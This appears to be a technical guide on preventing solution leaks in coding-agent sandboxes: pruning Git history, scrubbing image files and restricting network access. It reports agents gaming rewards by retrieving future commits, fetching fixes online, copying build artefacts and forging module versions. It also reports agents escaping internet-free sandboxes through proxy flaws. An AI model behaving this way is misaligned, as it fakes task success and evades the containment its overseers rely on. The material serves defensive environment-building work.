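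| Shallow clone of the base commit | Clean only if the download starts at the base commit | As deep as the builder chose | Both usually work; commands that need older commits fail |

Pruning to the base commit is the best default for repository repair. It leaves the agent with roughly what a developer would have had on the day of the bug report, and the grader needs no special handling. The single-commit design is better when earlier history contains the answer or the task doesn't need history. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a similar approach, with history kept up to the base commit for repair tasks and removed from tasks in Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, when they don't need it. A shallow clone saves download time and disk space but isolates the agent no better than a properly pruned repository.

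### Clean-ups that missed part of the history

SWE-bench exposed fixes through its repositories' Git history until 2025, when users reported the leak in issue 465 on the project's GitHub page. The script for the Django image reset the files and removed the remote, which deletes the remote-tracking branches but leaves the tags and the reflog.

At first, the leak seems to have had little effect on scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old SWE-bench Verified logs with a model-based tool. It found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes opened future commits, but found no case where the model had opened the actual fix. In one rollout, the model searched for a number connected with the issue's tests and found a later commit that changed those tests. CAISI acknowledges that the tool could have missed cases.

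Training on uncleaned images was more harmful. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Qwen3-32B tended to earn reward by looking at future commits. The developers measured this by counting telltale phrases in its commands.

SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future commit history from their images in pull request 471 and did further clean-up in pull request 533 in early 2026. But correcting the public images doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Cursor's copies predated the fix, and Xiaomi had to switch to the newest images for evaluation and clean its own training images separately.

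A correction can also miss some of the tasks. The clean-up of SWE-bench Multilingual covered only Python. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that for the other languages, the image-building code removed the remote but left the local history intact, so agents could match a pull request number in the task description to the commit that fixed the bug.

Adams and colleagues found that the published images for SWE-PolyBench, another multilingual benchmark, did not contain the leak, but that rebuilding them from the benchmark's code would bring it back. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree, through version-control history or web search. Poolside patched the affected images and sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers.

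A stated policy is also weak evidence that the clean-up worked on every task. Xiaomi's report describes removing later commits throughout, yet Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on the main branch in 519 of the 2,698 tasks (19%) in the MiMo coding environment. The tasks they ran may differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, but a team that relied on the published description would have trained on hundreds of tasks that exposed the solution.

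### When the answer predates the task

Deleting later commits does not help if the answer is in the base commit or an earlier one. According to Zarov and colleagues, the training collection SWE-smith had this problem. It applied each task's bug to working code as an uncommitted change, so an agent could see the exact bug by comparing the files with the current commit, and remove it by restoring the committed version.

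When a task uses an artificial bug, committing the bug on top of the existing history leaves the correct code in the parent commit. The safe course is to make the buggy version of the repository the only commit and delete all earlier history.

Real bugs can have the same problem, because maintainers may merge a fix, revert it and merge it again later, or a fix may reach another branch by an unusual route. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a searchable index of the code helps an agent, using 91 tasks from two benchmarks. They pruned the repository before each run and reviewed 386 recorded runs. In five, the agent had opened an old commit that changed a file the reference fix also changed.

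These commits belonged to the history before the base commit, so the pruning correctly kept them. Bhola and colleagues classed all five as leaks and excluded them whether or not the agent succeeded, which changed every reported measure by less than one percentage point. Five may be an overcount, because a change to the same file is not necessarily the same fix. The review could also catch only commits that agents opened, and training gives an agent many more chances to find one.

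A developer can look for such cases before training. Git's `patch-id` command computes a fingerprint of a change that ignores whitespace and line numbers. If the fingerprint of the reference fix matches that of any commit in the earlier history, the task leaks the fix. This check misses a fix that the maintainers split up or combined with other work, so it helps to also search the history for a distinctive line that the fix adds. The developer can then drop any task that leaks or give it a single-commit repository.

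### Checking the repository instead of the script

Liu and colleagues let any step of their clean-up fail without stopping the rollout, because garbage collection on a large repository can be slow. A failed or missing clean-up therefore looks the same as a successful one, since the container still starts, the agent still works and rewards still arrive. To catch these failures, they check the *postcondition*, the state the repository should be in afterwards, rather than whether each command reported success. No refs and no remotes may remain. With this check, they found that an earlier run had gone 240 steps without any pruning. Judging by their leaky run, that is long enough for a policy to learn to search future history habitually.

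This check would catch a clean-up that never ran, but not one in which only the last step failed. If garbage collection times out after the refs and remotes are removed, the check passes even though the fix is still on disk. Bhola and colleagues use a script that searches the remaining objects after pruning and cancels the run if any belong to a future commit. It cancelled 12 runs, four in each of the three agent setups they were comparing.

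A strict version of this test lists every object in the repository and subtracts those that the base commit needs:

```
comm -13 \
  <(git rev-list --objects "$BASE" | cut -d' ' -f1 | sort -u) \
  <(git cat-file --batch-all-objects \
      --batch-check='%(objectname)' | sort -u)
```

The output should be empty except for any tag objects the developer chose to keep. The test covers blobs as well as commits, so it catches a corrected file that remains after its commit is gone. It also covers objects that the repository reads from another store on the same disk, which pruning doesn't remove. If either Git command fails, the surrounding script must fail the check, because an empty list of stored objects would otherwise look like a pass.

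A second, simpler test looks up the reference fix by its hash, which the dataset usually records, and passes if the lookup fails. It is quick enough to run before every rollout, but it checks only one commit, and the same change may exist under another hash.

Cleaning the image once at build time is better than cleaning every container. Slow garbage collection then delays a build instead of a rollout, and an image that fails a check can be kept out of training. The checks should still run when each sandbox starts, before the agent's first command, because a team may load an old image by mistake.

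### What clean-up did to scores

*Claw-SWE-Bench* gives the clearest measurement of the history leak alone. Its developers ran eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing future commits, using the same agent software, OpenClaw, each time. Their standard setup blocks outside network access except the connection to the model, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of local history. Cursor's score gaps, by contrast, combine the effects of history and network controls.

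None of the eight models scored higher after the clean-up. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 (15 tasks) and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0 (6 tasks). Each figure comes from a single run per condition, so Qwen's loss could easily be chance. The agreement across models is less likely to be chance, because if the clean-up had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that none of the eight would rise is about 1 in 256. As with other score gaps, the losses probably understate how often the agents looked up fixes.

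Superconductor built a benchmark from ten merged pull requests in its own codebase and reviewed 339 attempts by 38 combinations of model, settings and agent software. Agents ran Git commands, most often `git log`, in all 339 attempts, so Git use alone is weak evidence that an agent looked up the solution. In 49 attempts (14%), the agent retrieved the merged solution, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it while writing its own in the other 17. Twelve of the 49 used GitHub's command-line tool, API or search.

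In 30 attempts, Grok 4.5 produced 20 of the 49 cases. Rajendhran writes that such cases had been uncommon before the company tested that model. A benchmark or training environment can therefore seem sound for months and then fail with a new model.

Superconductor then pruned the repositories, blocked web access to GitHub and reran the contaminated attempts. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. With only ten tasks, some of the movement could be chance, and the company changed two controls at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from pruning. The work logs are better evidence that the clean-up worked, because they contained no reference to the merged commit or any other commit from after the starting point. Only two agents tried to fetch more history when they found it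 had been cut off.

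## Removing copies of the fix left elsewhere in the image

Pruning a repository deletes the fix only from Git's storage, and other files in the image may also contain it. Developers have to apply the reference fix at least once to confirm that the hidden tests pass with it. If they do this in the container that later becomes the image, they can leave behind the patch file, the test log, compiled code and an installed copy of the corrected project.

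### How the copies get there

*MiMo-V2.6* found that building a project with the reference fix applied left traces of the fix in the image. It now deletes build logs, the grader's outputs, leftover patches, and any project-generated binaries or bytecode (the intermediate form into which Python and Java compile source code). It also cleans any cache that may contain the solution, including caches outside the repository. Logs can contain the fix because pytest, Python's most common test runner, prints the source code around a failure, and the corrected code may fail an unrelated test.

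Tasks made by deleting a feature carry a greater risk because the project originally contained the whole answer, and any earlier build may have kept a copy. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) remove working code from a project and ask the agent to write it again. Their clean-up removes compiled outputs, cached copies, files left by the agents that constructed the task, and the feature's original tests.

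*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two leaks in Cursor's training on synthetic tasks, some of which Cursor makes by deleting features. In one, the model found a cache left by a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Deleting the cache closes the first leak without breaking the project. The second is harder, because a project that needs the library to run also needs its bytecode.

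The build can also pull in a copy. Zarov and colleagues found that in a decompilation task, where the agent reconstructs source code from a compiled program, a submission could make the compiler include the original source file.

### Two copies that agents used

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways models copied existing code during training and evaluation. One used Git history, on a Django task, and the other two used ordinary files.

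The first of these came from a task in CodeWorld, the team's collection of tasks that ask for a complete new feature. When Python's standard tools build a package, they copy its modules into a directory called `build/lib`. In this task, that directory still held an implementation of the feature. The model copied that implementation into the directory where it was supposed to write its own.

The other case came from FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar tasks. The image contained a second copy of the project's code in a directory parallel to the one assigned to the agent. The model took the target code from there and then fixed the resulting import errors. Its work record therefore includes some real debugging, although the model copied the feature itself.

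Agents also recovered code from package archives and from the cache of Conda, a package manager. In one early training run, agents copied code in this way in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. In screening, a model failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of 3,122 CodeWorld tasks, so a copied feature may often have been the only success in its group. In response, Zhang and colleagues removed the build products, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source directories.

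### Images that agents build

Training needs more environments than people can build by hand, so some companies have agents build them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe how this works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An agent installs and tests a project interactively in a sandbox. It then calls the function `pack_diff`, which saves the changes on disk as a snapshot that the platform can use to start new sandboxes. This avoids a separate image build, but the snapshot also includes anything the agent should have deleted but did not.

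DeepSeek gives separate accounts to the agents that build environments and the agents that later work in them. This should keep the second group away from anything tied to the builder's identity, such as its credentials and earlier sandboxes. Separate accounts don't hide files inside the snapshot, so DeepSeek also removes leftover build data from the writable layer before packing it.

The platform's own records should also be checked for copies of the fix. Huang and colleagues saw agents search for leaked answers in the logs of the program that runs commands in each sandbox. If that program recorded a validation run, its log could contain the reference fix.

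An agent that builds images may also add unrequested content. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle 20 successive requests on one repository, used a model to repair 167 build recipes that had failed validation. A later audit found manipulations, including the names of hidden tests stored in image layers. The developers dropped all 32 flagged environments.

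### An image newer than the bug

An image can reveal that a fix exists without containing its source code. In Jain's jq example, the bug no longer appeared because the image dated from after the fix.

The agent could also run any input through the installed jq, a newer version that already had the fix, to see what the repaired program should print. The leak would be worse with a Python tool, because an installed Python package normally includes its source.

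Pinning system packages to the task's date would remove most such clues. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps dated snapshots of its package archive, and a build script can install from the snapshot for the day of the base commit. Those packages also include their documentation as it was that day, whereas a newer package may include a changelog that describes the fix.

But a distribution often packages old releases, so the dated jq might predate the bug, and the agent would again fail to reproduce it. For the project under repair, building the program from the base commit and removing the system's copy is safer. If another tool in the image needs that copy, the dated version is the better choice, although old packages contain known security flaws and may not work with a current base image.

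Version numbers give similar clues. The images that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* started from had package metadata that listed a future version of the project. *BOBA* reset this metadata to the base version, including the list of commands that the package installs. That list might otherwise include a command the agent has yet to write.

### Where copies of one Python module can sit

Take an invented Python package, `tablekit`, which an image stores in `/testbed`. The bug is in `reader.py`, and the reference fix adds a function called `split_quoted_fields`. Copies of the corrected module could be in any of these places:

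| Place | How a copy gets there | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `/testbed/build/lib/` | The build tools copy modules here before packing them | Delete it |
| `site-packages/` in any Python environment | An ordinary install copies the modules | Uninstall, then link the environment to `/testbed` |
| `dist/` and the caches of pip or uv | Installers keep wheels, which are zip archives of packages | Delete the project's own wheels |
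| Conda's `pkgs/` directory | Conda keeps downloaded archives and their unpacked files | Delete the project's own entries |
| `__pycache__/` | Python saves bytecode when it imports a module | Delete it |
| `.mypy_cache/` | A type checker saves function signatures | Delete it |
| `/tmp` and home directories | Builders leave patches, logs, shell history and unpacked sources | Empty them of build files |
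| A second source directory | A builder prepares or compares the fix there | Delete it |
| Inside another package | Some packages bundle their dependencies | Use a release from before the fix |

The copy in the last row is easy to overlook because it is inside pip, Python's package installer. Pip includes its own copy of the requests library, which is one of the projects in SWE-bench, so an image for repairing an old version of requests can contain a newer one. Deleting that copy would break pip, but installing a version of pip from the task's date solves the problem.

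### Searching for the fix by its content

A content search looks through the whole filesystem for lines that the reference fix adds and the base commit lacks. It can find copies in unusual places that a list of known locations would miss.

The search should run on the build machine, against files unpacked from the image, so the fix never enters the sandbox. Docker can export a container's filesystem for this purpose. In the script below, `CLONE` is a separate clone of the project, `BASE` is the base commit, `ROOT` holds the unpacked files and `fix.patch` is the reference fix.

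```
# Collect added lines that the base commit does not contain
grep '^+' fix.patch | grep -v '^+++ ' |
  sed 's/^+[[:space:]]*//' | awk 'length >= 20' | sort -u |
while IFS= read -r line; do
  git -C "$CLONE" grep -qF -e "$line" "$BASE" </dev/null ||
    printf '%s\n' "$line"
done > unique.txt

# List every file in the image that contains one of them
grep -rlaF -f unique.txt "$ROOT"
```

The length limit excludes short lines such as `return fields`, which could occur in any program. For `tablekit`, the search would keep the line that defines `split_quoted_fields` and find it in `build/lib`, an installed copy, a forgotten patch or a log that contains the source.

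A search for the fix's source lines would miss three kinds of file. Wheels and other archives are compressed, so the script has to unpack them first. Bytecode and type-checking caches store names but not source lines, so a second search for `split_quoted_fields` alone would find them. A later release may contain a reworded version of the fix, with none of the original lines. The developer can catch that by comparing every file called `reader.py` with the base commit's version.

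If a fix only deletes a line or changes `<` to `<=`, it may add nothing distinctive. `unique.txt` may then be empty, and the search will find nothing however many copies exist. The script should treat an empty list as a failed check and rely on the filename comparison instead. The script should also run the search once on a container with the fix applied, where it should find the corrected file.

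### A cleaning order

The order of the steps matters because installing and testing a project both create new files.

1. Validate the reference fix in a separate container and discard that container. Build the image from the base commit, with system packages from the task's date.
2. Find every installed copy of the project and uninstall it. Reinstall the base version in editable mode, which links Python to the repository instead of copying the modules.
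3. Run `git clean -xdn` in the repository. It lists untracked and ignored files without deleting them. Delete everything on the list that the build and the tests don't need.
4. Clear build files from the temporary and home directories, delete the logs, and remove the project's own entries from package caches.
5. Run the content search and the filename comparison.
6. Test the cleaned image in fresh containers, with and without the reference fix, and discard them too.

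The last step is to check that the clean-up didn't delete too much. Ye and colleagues run the tests in six fresh containers for each task. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the starting code and pass in the four that hold the reference solution. Saving any of those four as the image would put the solution back into it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* adds checks on the finished image. A script confirms that the working files match the base commit byte for byte and that Python imports the project from the repository. A checklist also requires an empty `/tmp` and a plausible size for each layer, since an unexpectedly large layer may contain a leftover copy of the fix.

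When a build script deletes a file that an earlier layer added, Docker hides the file but keeps it in the earlier layer. An agent with ordinary rights can't see it, but anyone who downloads the image can extract it. Copying the cleaned files into a new image creates an image without the old layers.

Developers can also avoid much of this work by starting from an empty environment and adding only what the task requires, as *IQuest-Q1* does for some tasks. Its containers for ProgramBench, which asks agents to recreate whole programs, hold only the compiled original and the task's documentation. Repair tasks need far more, including the repository and everything required to build it, but the approach still applies because a developer is less likely to overlook a leak when copying in known files than when searching for files to delete.

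### What has to stay

The agent must be able to rebuild the project and run its tests, often without network access. *MiMo-V2.6* therefore keeps the third-party dependencies needed for offline rebuilding, and Ye and colleagues also keep test data and build scripts. Emptying every package cache, though simpler than removing only the project's own entries, could delete a compiler plug-in or build tool that the next rebuild needs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also keeps the Git-ignored files that the base tests use and records them in a list that only the root user can change.

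Keeping only the packages that the reference fix uses may be too strict, because a different solution that might be correct can fail without the packages it needs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined this in Go, where projects declare the exact versions of the modules they depend on. It rebuilt the dependency caches for 11 tasks from repositories with the reference fix applied. Six rejected solutions had required module versions that these caches lacked. The paper chose tasks that were exposed to this problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is. If the fix adds a dependency, the developer can include reasonable alternatives and tell the agent which packages are available. This also makes the added package less of a hint.

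Agents sometimes respond to a missing package by faking it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Gemini invented checksum entries or edited the shared module cache in three tasks, and that Claude Opus 5 and Inkling forged a module version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in the clean grading container, because the forged files weren't part of the patch. A training setup that graded these solutions in the agent's container would have rewarded the forgery.

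## Restricting the network

Even after every copy of the fix has been removed from the image, an agent with an open internet connection can download it with a single command. The merged pull request, the project's later releases and other people's forks are all public. Network restrictions block these downloads, but they have to withstand a policy that training has rewarded for finding gaps.

### Where agents turned after the clean-up

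After Zarov and colleagues removed the later commits from OpenSWE, a collection of repository repair tasks, 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the other 42. They made up 36% of the sessions but received about 87% of the total reward (24 × 0.58 ≈ 13.9 out of 16.0). In SWE-rebench V2, another training collection, 11 of the 19 rewards of 1.0 came from network fetches.

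The agents chose whether to fetch upstream code, and may have done so more often on some tasks than on others, so the gap of 0.53 isn't a clean measure of what fetching adds. Still, nearly all the reward went to sessions that had downloaded upstream code, so a developer who cleans the history but leaves the network open may only be training agents to look for that code online instead of in the history.

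### Five designs, from strictest to loosest

The information available to a filter determines what it can block. A program that fetches a web page first looks up the site's IP address and connects to a numbered port there. It then sends a request, usually inside an encrypted TLS tunnel. The request has a method, such as GET to read or POST to send data, and a path, which is the part of the web address after the host name. A filter on IP addresses can't read the path, and a filter on command text doesn't inspect network traffic at all.

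| Design | What it stops | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Every remote copy of the fix | Copies in the image; recall | All downloads; online documentation; tests that contact websites |
| Package proxy only | Code hosts, search engines, issue trackers | Later releases of the project in the registry | Anything that no registry carries |
| Rules on host, path and method | Listed copies on hosts that the task otherwise needs | Copies that nobody listed | Tools that reject the proxy's certificate; downloads that no rule foresaw |
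| Blocked code hosts | The repository and pull request on the listed sites | Registries, issue trackers, unlisted mirrors | Build tools and release notes stored on those sites |
| Filter on command text | Commands that openly name a repository | Requests whose address isn't in the command | Harmless commands that contain the same words |

Disconnecting the sandbox from the network is the best default for repairing old bugs, because nobody has to list the online copies of the fix and the developer can install the dependencies of a known base commit in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* uses network-isolated containers to keep out upstream fixes and other package versions, and it also instructs the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. The main drawback is the preparation required, since a dependency missing from the image stays missing for the whole rollout.

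A sandbox can run without a network only if the program that runs the agent stays outside and passes commands in. If that program runs inside, it needs a connection to the model. Liu and colleagues keep one tunnel open to their trainer for this. Such a tunnel should carry only requests for the model's next output. Some commercial model services also offer web search, and a tunnel that allowed it would let web content into the sandbox.

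A package proxy is a server that downloads packages from public registries on the sandbox's behalf. If it is the only permitted destination, the agent can install a missing library but can't open GitHub or a search engine. Liu and colleagues use a proxy that requires a login and serves only their sandboxes. Cursor's strict setup also allows connections only to a list of registries. DeepSeek's platform controls access to each registry separately, so Huang and colleagues can let a Python task use PyPI but not npm, the JavaScript registry.

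### Registries also hold the answer

A package registry distributes source code, including the source of the project under repair. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a task to fix a bug in how pytest imported configuration files on Windows. The agent installed a newer release of pytest and read its source to check for a more recent fix. On a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, the agent queried the registry for later versions. Huang and colleagues also saw agents install newer releases to look for the code the agents were supposed to write.

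Go's public module proxy, the usual source of Go packages, exposes even more. Go can refer to an unreleased commit by a *pseudo-version*, a version number built from the commit's date and hash. Zarov and colleagues found that the proxy would serve any later commit of a task's repository by its pseudo-version, so an agent can get the fix before the maintainers have released it. Forks under other owners carry the same tags, so the proxy may also hold the fix under several other names.

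A package proxy can close this route by blocking the project by name, blocking every package published after the base commit, or both. A name ban is easy to write, but it misses forks and packages that bundle a copy of the project. A date limit also blocks any of those published after the base commit. It rarely causes trouble, because a repository from 2021 was built with packages available in 2021. If a solution needs a newer library, the developer can permit that library individually.

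The proxy has to apply the date limit itself. The Python installer uv has an option to ignore packages published after a given date, which is useful when building an image, but during a rollout the agent writes its own commands and can leave the option out.

### Rules on host, path and method

Some tasks need more than packages. Zarov and colleagues built a proxy that checks each request against an ordered list of rules, each of which can allow or deny a particular host, path and method. The task's own rules come first, followed by ready-made groups of rules for common sources, including PyPI, npm, Go modules, Rust and Ubuntu packages, and Hugging Face's file servers. A final rule denies everything else. These rules let the team's machine-learning environments download pretrained models from Hugging Face but not datasets, some of which could contain the answers.

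To read the URL path, the proxy has to decrypt the TLS traffic, so it presents its own certificate in place of the website's. Tools in the sandbox have to trust that certificate, but some keep their own list of trusted certificates and can't connect until the image builder adds the proxy's certificate to it. Testing every package manager in the image for this is worthwhile, because an agent that hits a certificate error may spend many turns on a problem unrelated to the bug.

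When the proxy refuses a request, it returns error code 403 with a reason, so the tool fails at once. A filter that silently drops traffic leaves the tool waiting and often retrying, which uses up the rollout's time limit. The agent also reads the reason, which should state that the destination is not permitted without hinting at what is there.

The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests that a network policy would deny but lets them through. Developers can use it to find out what network access ordinary work on a task needs before they enforce the policy. Rollouts recorded in this mode shouldn't be used for training, since the agent can still get the fix over the network.

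### A rule list for one Go task

In an invented example, the maintainers of a Go library called `quotecsv` keep it on GitHub under the name `example-org`. Programs can also import it through an address on the project's own domain, and one developer maintains a public fork. The agent may need to download other Go modules but must not get a later version of this one. The proxy reads the rules from the top and applies the first that matches. An asterisk at the end of a path stands for any further text, including slashes.

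```
   action  method  host              path
1  deny    any     proxy.golang.org  /github.com/example-org/quotecsv/*
2  deny    any     proxy.golang.org  /go.quotecsv.example/*
3  deny    any     proxy.golang.org  /github.com/fork-owner/quotecsv/*
4  allow   GET     proxy.golang.org  /*
5  allow   GET     sum.golang.org    /*
6  deny    any     any               /*
```

Rules 1 to 3 block access to the project, under both of its names, and to the fork. Rule 4 permits Go modules in general. Rule 5 permits Go's checksum database, which the `go` command uses to verify downloads. The database holds hashes of modules, not their source.

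| Request | First matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download a text-encoding library that the project imports | 4 | Allowed |
| List the available versions of `quotecsv` | 1 | Refused |
| Download a later commit of `quotecsv` by pseudo-version | 1 | Refused |
| Download the newest tag from the fork | 3 | Refused |
| Open the merged pull request on GitHub | 6 | Refused |
| Send data to the module proxy with POST | 6 | Refused |

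If rule 4 came first, it would match the requests for the later commit and the fork's newest tag, and the proxy would never reach the denials. Zarov and colleagues therefore put the denials for a task's repository and its forks ahead of the general group for Go.

The denials don't normally stop the project from building, because Go compiles it from the repository on disk. The build can fail, though, when one of the project's dependencies itself depends on an older release of the project, since Go may then request that release's list of requirements from the module proxy. An extra rule at the top that allows that exact release fixes this.

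Small errors in a path can also make a denial rule useless. In requests to the module proxy, Go writes each capital letter in a module's name as an exclamation mark followed by its lowercase form. A rule written with the capital letter never matches, so the general permission allows the request. The developer should test each denial by sending the request it is meant to block.

Forks are the weakest part of the list because a popular project may have hundreds, and a copy that someone uploaded separately won't appear among them. For such a project, it is safer to replace rule 4 with one rule for each module that the project and a reasonable solution would need. The agent then can't use an unexpected library, but nobody has to find every copy of the fix.

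### Blocking code hosts

The opposite approach is to leave the web open and block only the sites known to host the repository. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow et al., 2026) uses this approach for a benchmark in which agents upgrade vulnerable dependencies in 43 real projects. It blocks GitHub and three services that serve copies of GitHub files. Agents can still reach package registries, as well as changelogs and migration guides on other sites.

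This suits their tasks, because the agent is supposed to install a newer release of a package. But in ordinary bug repair, the newer release may contain the answer. Agents can also find the answer on sites that don't host code. In a Django case from *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent looked for the original fix in the change history of the project's bug tracker. Adams and colleagues also saw agents move on from GitHub to other parts of the web.

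Blocking GitHub also removes things that builds need. Pasiunaite and colleagues had to add the build tool Gradle to their images in advance, and their agents lost access to release notes hosted on GitHub. Two of the 43 projects fetch files from GitHub during setup, so the team exempted them from the block. In those two, only the agent's web-fetching tool was restricted, and the shell could still reach GitHub. Opening GitHub for setup and closing it before the agent's first command would have avoided the exemption.

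A developer who gives the agent a web tool has to restrict that tool separately from the shell. The team added matching rules to the web-fetching tool of Claude Code, the agent program they tested, and left GitHub's command-line client out of the sandbox. Search tools often run on the model provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect.

### Filtering the text of commands

The Qwen3-Coder-Next developers considered it unreasonable to disable the network completely, because agents use it to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. When agents tried to recover the deleted history from GitHub, the developers added a filter to the agents' tool calls. It blocks any call that contains both a repository link and a word associated with network access, such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and tells the agent which action is prohibited.

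The developers report that the filter effectively eliminated reward hacking. They base this on a manual inspection of rollouts and don't give the rate of cheating before or after filtering. Inspectors tend to look for patterns they already know, so they may miss the same methods that the filter misses. The average length of an attempt also rose from 50 to 130 turns during the filtered run. The developers think this shows that the model had learned to work on longer tasks, which is plausible, but an agent that keeps searching for an answer also takes more turns.

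The filter can miss a network request because a command need not contain the address it contacts. The agent that installed a newer pytest named only a package and a version, and a script or configuration file can hold an address that never appears in the command. The filter can also block legitimate work. Many projects include a `git clone` command with a GitHub link in their documentation, and an agent that edits the page containing it would trigger the rule.

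A text filter is still useful as an alarm, because it adds almost no overhead and each match marks a rollout that somebody should read. It shouldn't be the only measure preventing the agent from finding the fix.

### Where enforcement has to sit

To be reliable, a network restriction must act on the traffic itself, at a point that no command in the sandbox can change. A proxy setting inside the sandbox does not do this, because programs such as pip and curl get the proxy address from environment variables, which the agent can read and unset. Unsetting them removes the restriction if the sandbox also has a direct route to the internet, but just cuts the agent off if the only route leads to the proxy. Liu and colleagues therefore treat proxy settings as a way to connect the sandbox, never as a way to contain it.

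The software that connects the containers to the network restricts their traffic. Its network policy denies all direct outbound traffic by default, including traffic to the cloud metadata service, and leaves only the tunnel to the trainer and the package proxy. At start-up, a probe of the metadata service checks that the policy is in force. One of the three addresses it tries is an IPv6 address, which is sensible because a rule written for IPv4 doesn't cover IPv6.

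The probe tests only the metadata service. A sandbox that blocked those three addresses but still allowed access to GitHub would pass, so it makes sense to add a code host and an ordinary website to the list.

DeepSeek enforces its network rules in the host machine's kernel with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. As Huang and colleagues describe, each sandbox has its own program and its own allow-list of IP addresses, ports and protocols, and the program rejects all other traffic. The filter applies to every process in the sandbox, whatever its proxy settings.

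However, an address filter can only permit or refuse PyPI as a whole. It can't distinguish old releases from new ones, so the package server has to do that. Many unrelated websites at large hosting companies also share IP addresses, so permitting one may open access to the others. A developer can avoid this by permitting only an internal package mirror with its own address. Huang and colleagues measured the speed and memory use of their platform but not how far these controls reduced cheating.

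Zarov and colleagues enforce their rules at the proxy and through a network policy in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The proxy can check paths, which a standard Kubernetes network policy can't do, but only for traffic that reaches it. The network policy can force all traffic through the proxy. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's networking software doesn't support the feature, in which case the policy has no effect. A start-up probe detects this problem.

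Name lookups and internal traffic are easy to overlook. Looking up a website's address sends a message to a name server, which may pass it on to outside servers, so a sandbox that allows lookups may still send data out even if all other traffic is blocked. If the proxy looks up names itself, the sandbox doesn't need a name server. Default denial also has to cover the company's internal addresses. Huang and colleagues saw agents scan ports and services for mirrors they could reach, and an internal copy of a code host can contain the same fix as the public one.

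### Network policies that change by phase

A rollout has up to three phases with different network needs. Setup may have to clone a repository and install packages, the agent then works with as little access as the task allows, and grading may need a few more downloads. A single network policy for all three would have to give the agent access to everything setup needs, often including the site that holds the fix.

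| Phase | What runs | Suitable access | Before the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The developer's scripts | Code host and registries | Close every connection and confirm the new network policy |
| Agent | The agent's commands | None, or an ordered rule list | Stop every process the agent started |
| Grading | The hidden tests and the agent's code | Dependencies only, with the project still denied | – |

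In the environments that Zarov and colleagues built, the agent's network policy replaces the old one before the agent runs its first command. The function that makes the switch returns only when the new policy is in force, so the agent cannot act under the old one. By then the proxy has also closed every connection opened under the old policy, including tunnels still waiting for a reply from an outside server.

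Closing old connections is necessary because many filters check a connection only when it opens. Programs often reuse open connections, so a process left over from setup could keep sending requests through one after the rules change. If a setup script requests a large archive just before the change, the archive could also reach the sandbox after the agent has started.

Network access also needs to be restricted during grading, because the hidden tests run code that the agent wrote. If the network is open again, that code could download a newer release of the project and use it to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues block the network while the agent works and provide a proxy during grading for dependencies, such as Go modules that a solution adds. Such a proxy should still block the project and its forks. The agent's processes have to end before the proxy becomes available,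 because one left running in the background could also use it.

Developers who install everything when they build the image can skip the setup phase. The sandbox then never has a connection to the code host, so developers don't risk failing to turn one off.

### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

People who write an allow-list usually consider what data could leave through each destination, but with capable agents they also have to consider what each destination can itself reach. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models in an internal evaluation without direct internet access got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package proxy they were allowed to use. In September, an agent in a training sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access reached the public web through a gap in the restrictions. The automatic stop failed, and someone took more than two hours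 to end the run by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

Services that seem unrelated to the web can also give a sandbox internet access. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced the connections available to its sandboxes but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had agents look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found flaws in almost all the remaining services, and that each flaw gave some limited form of internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training its most advanced models with no internet access.

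Any service the sandbox is allowed to reach is therefore part of its boundary, like the firewall. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were exposed to the public internet. In practice, the service needs prompt security updates and a separate login for the sandbox with the fewest possible rights, and it should not accept a request merely because it comes from inside the company.

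For a package proxy, GitLab also advises blocking every function that a build program doesn't use. The sandbox only needs to download packages, so it has no reason to reach the proxy's administrative or configuration pages. The proxy should be able to connect only to the registries it serves, so that someone who takes it over can't use it to reach the rest of the internet.

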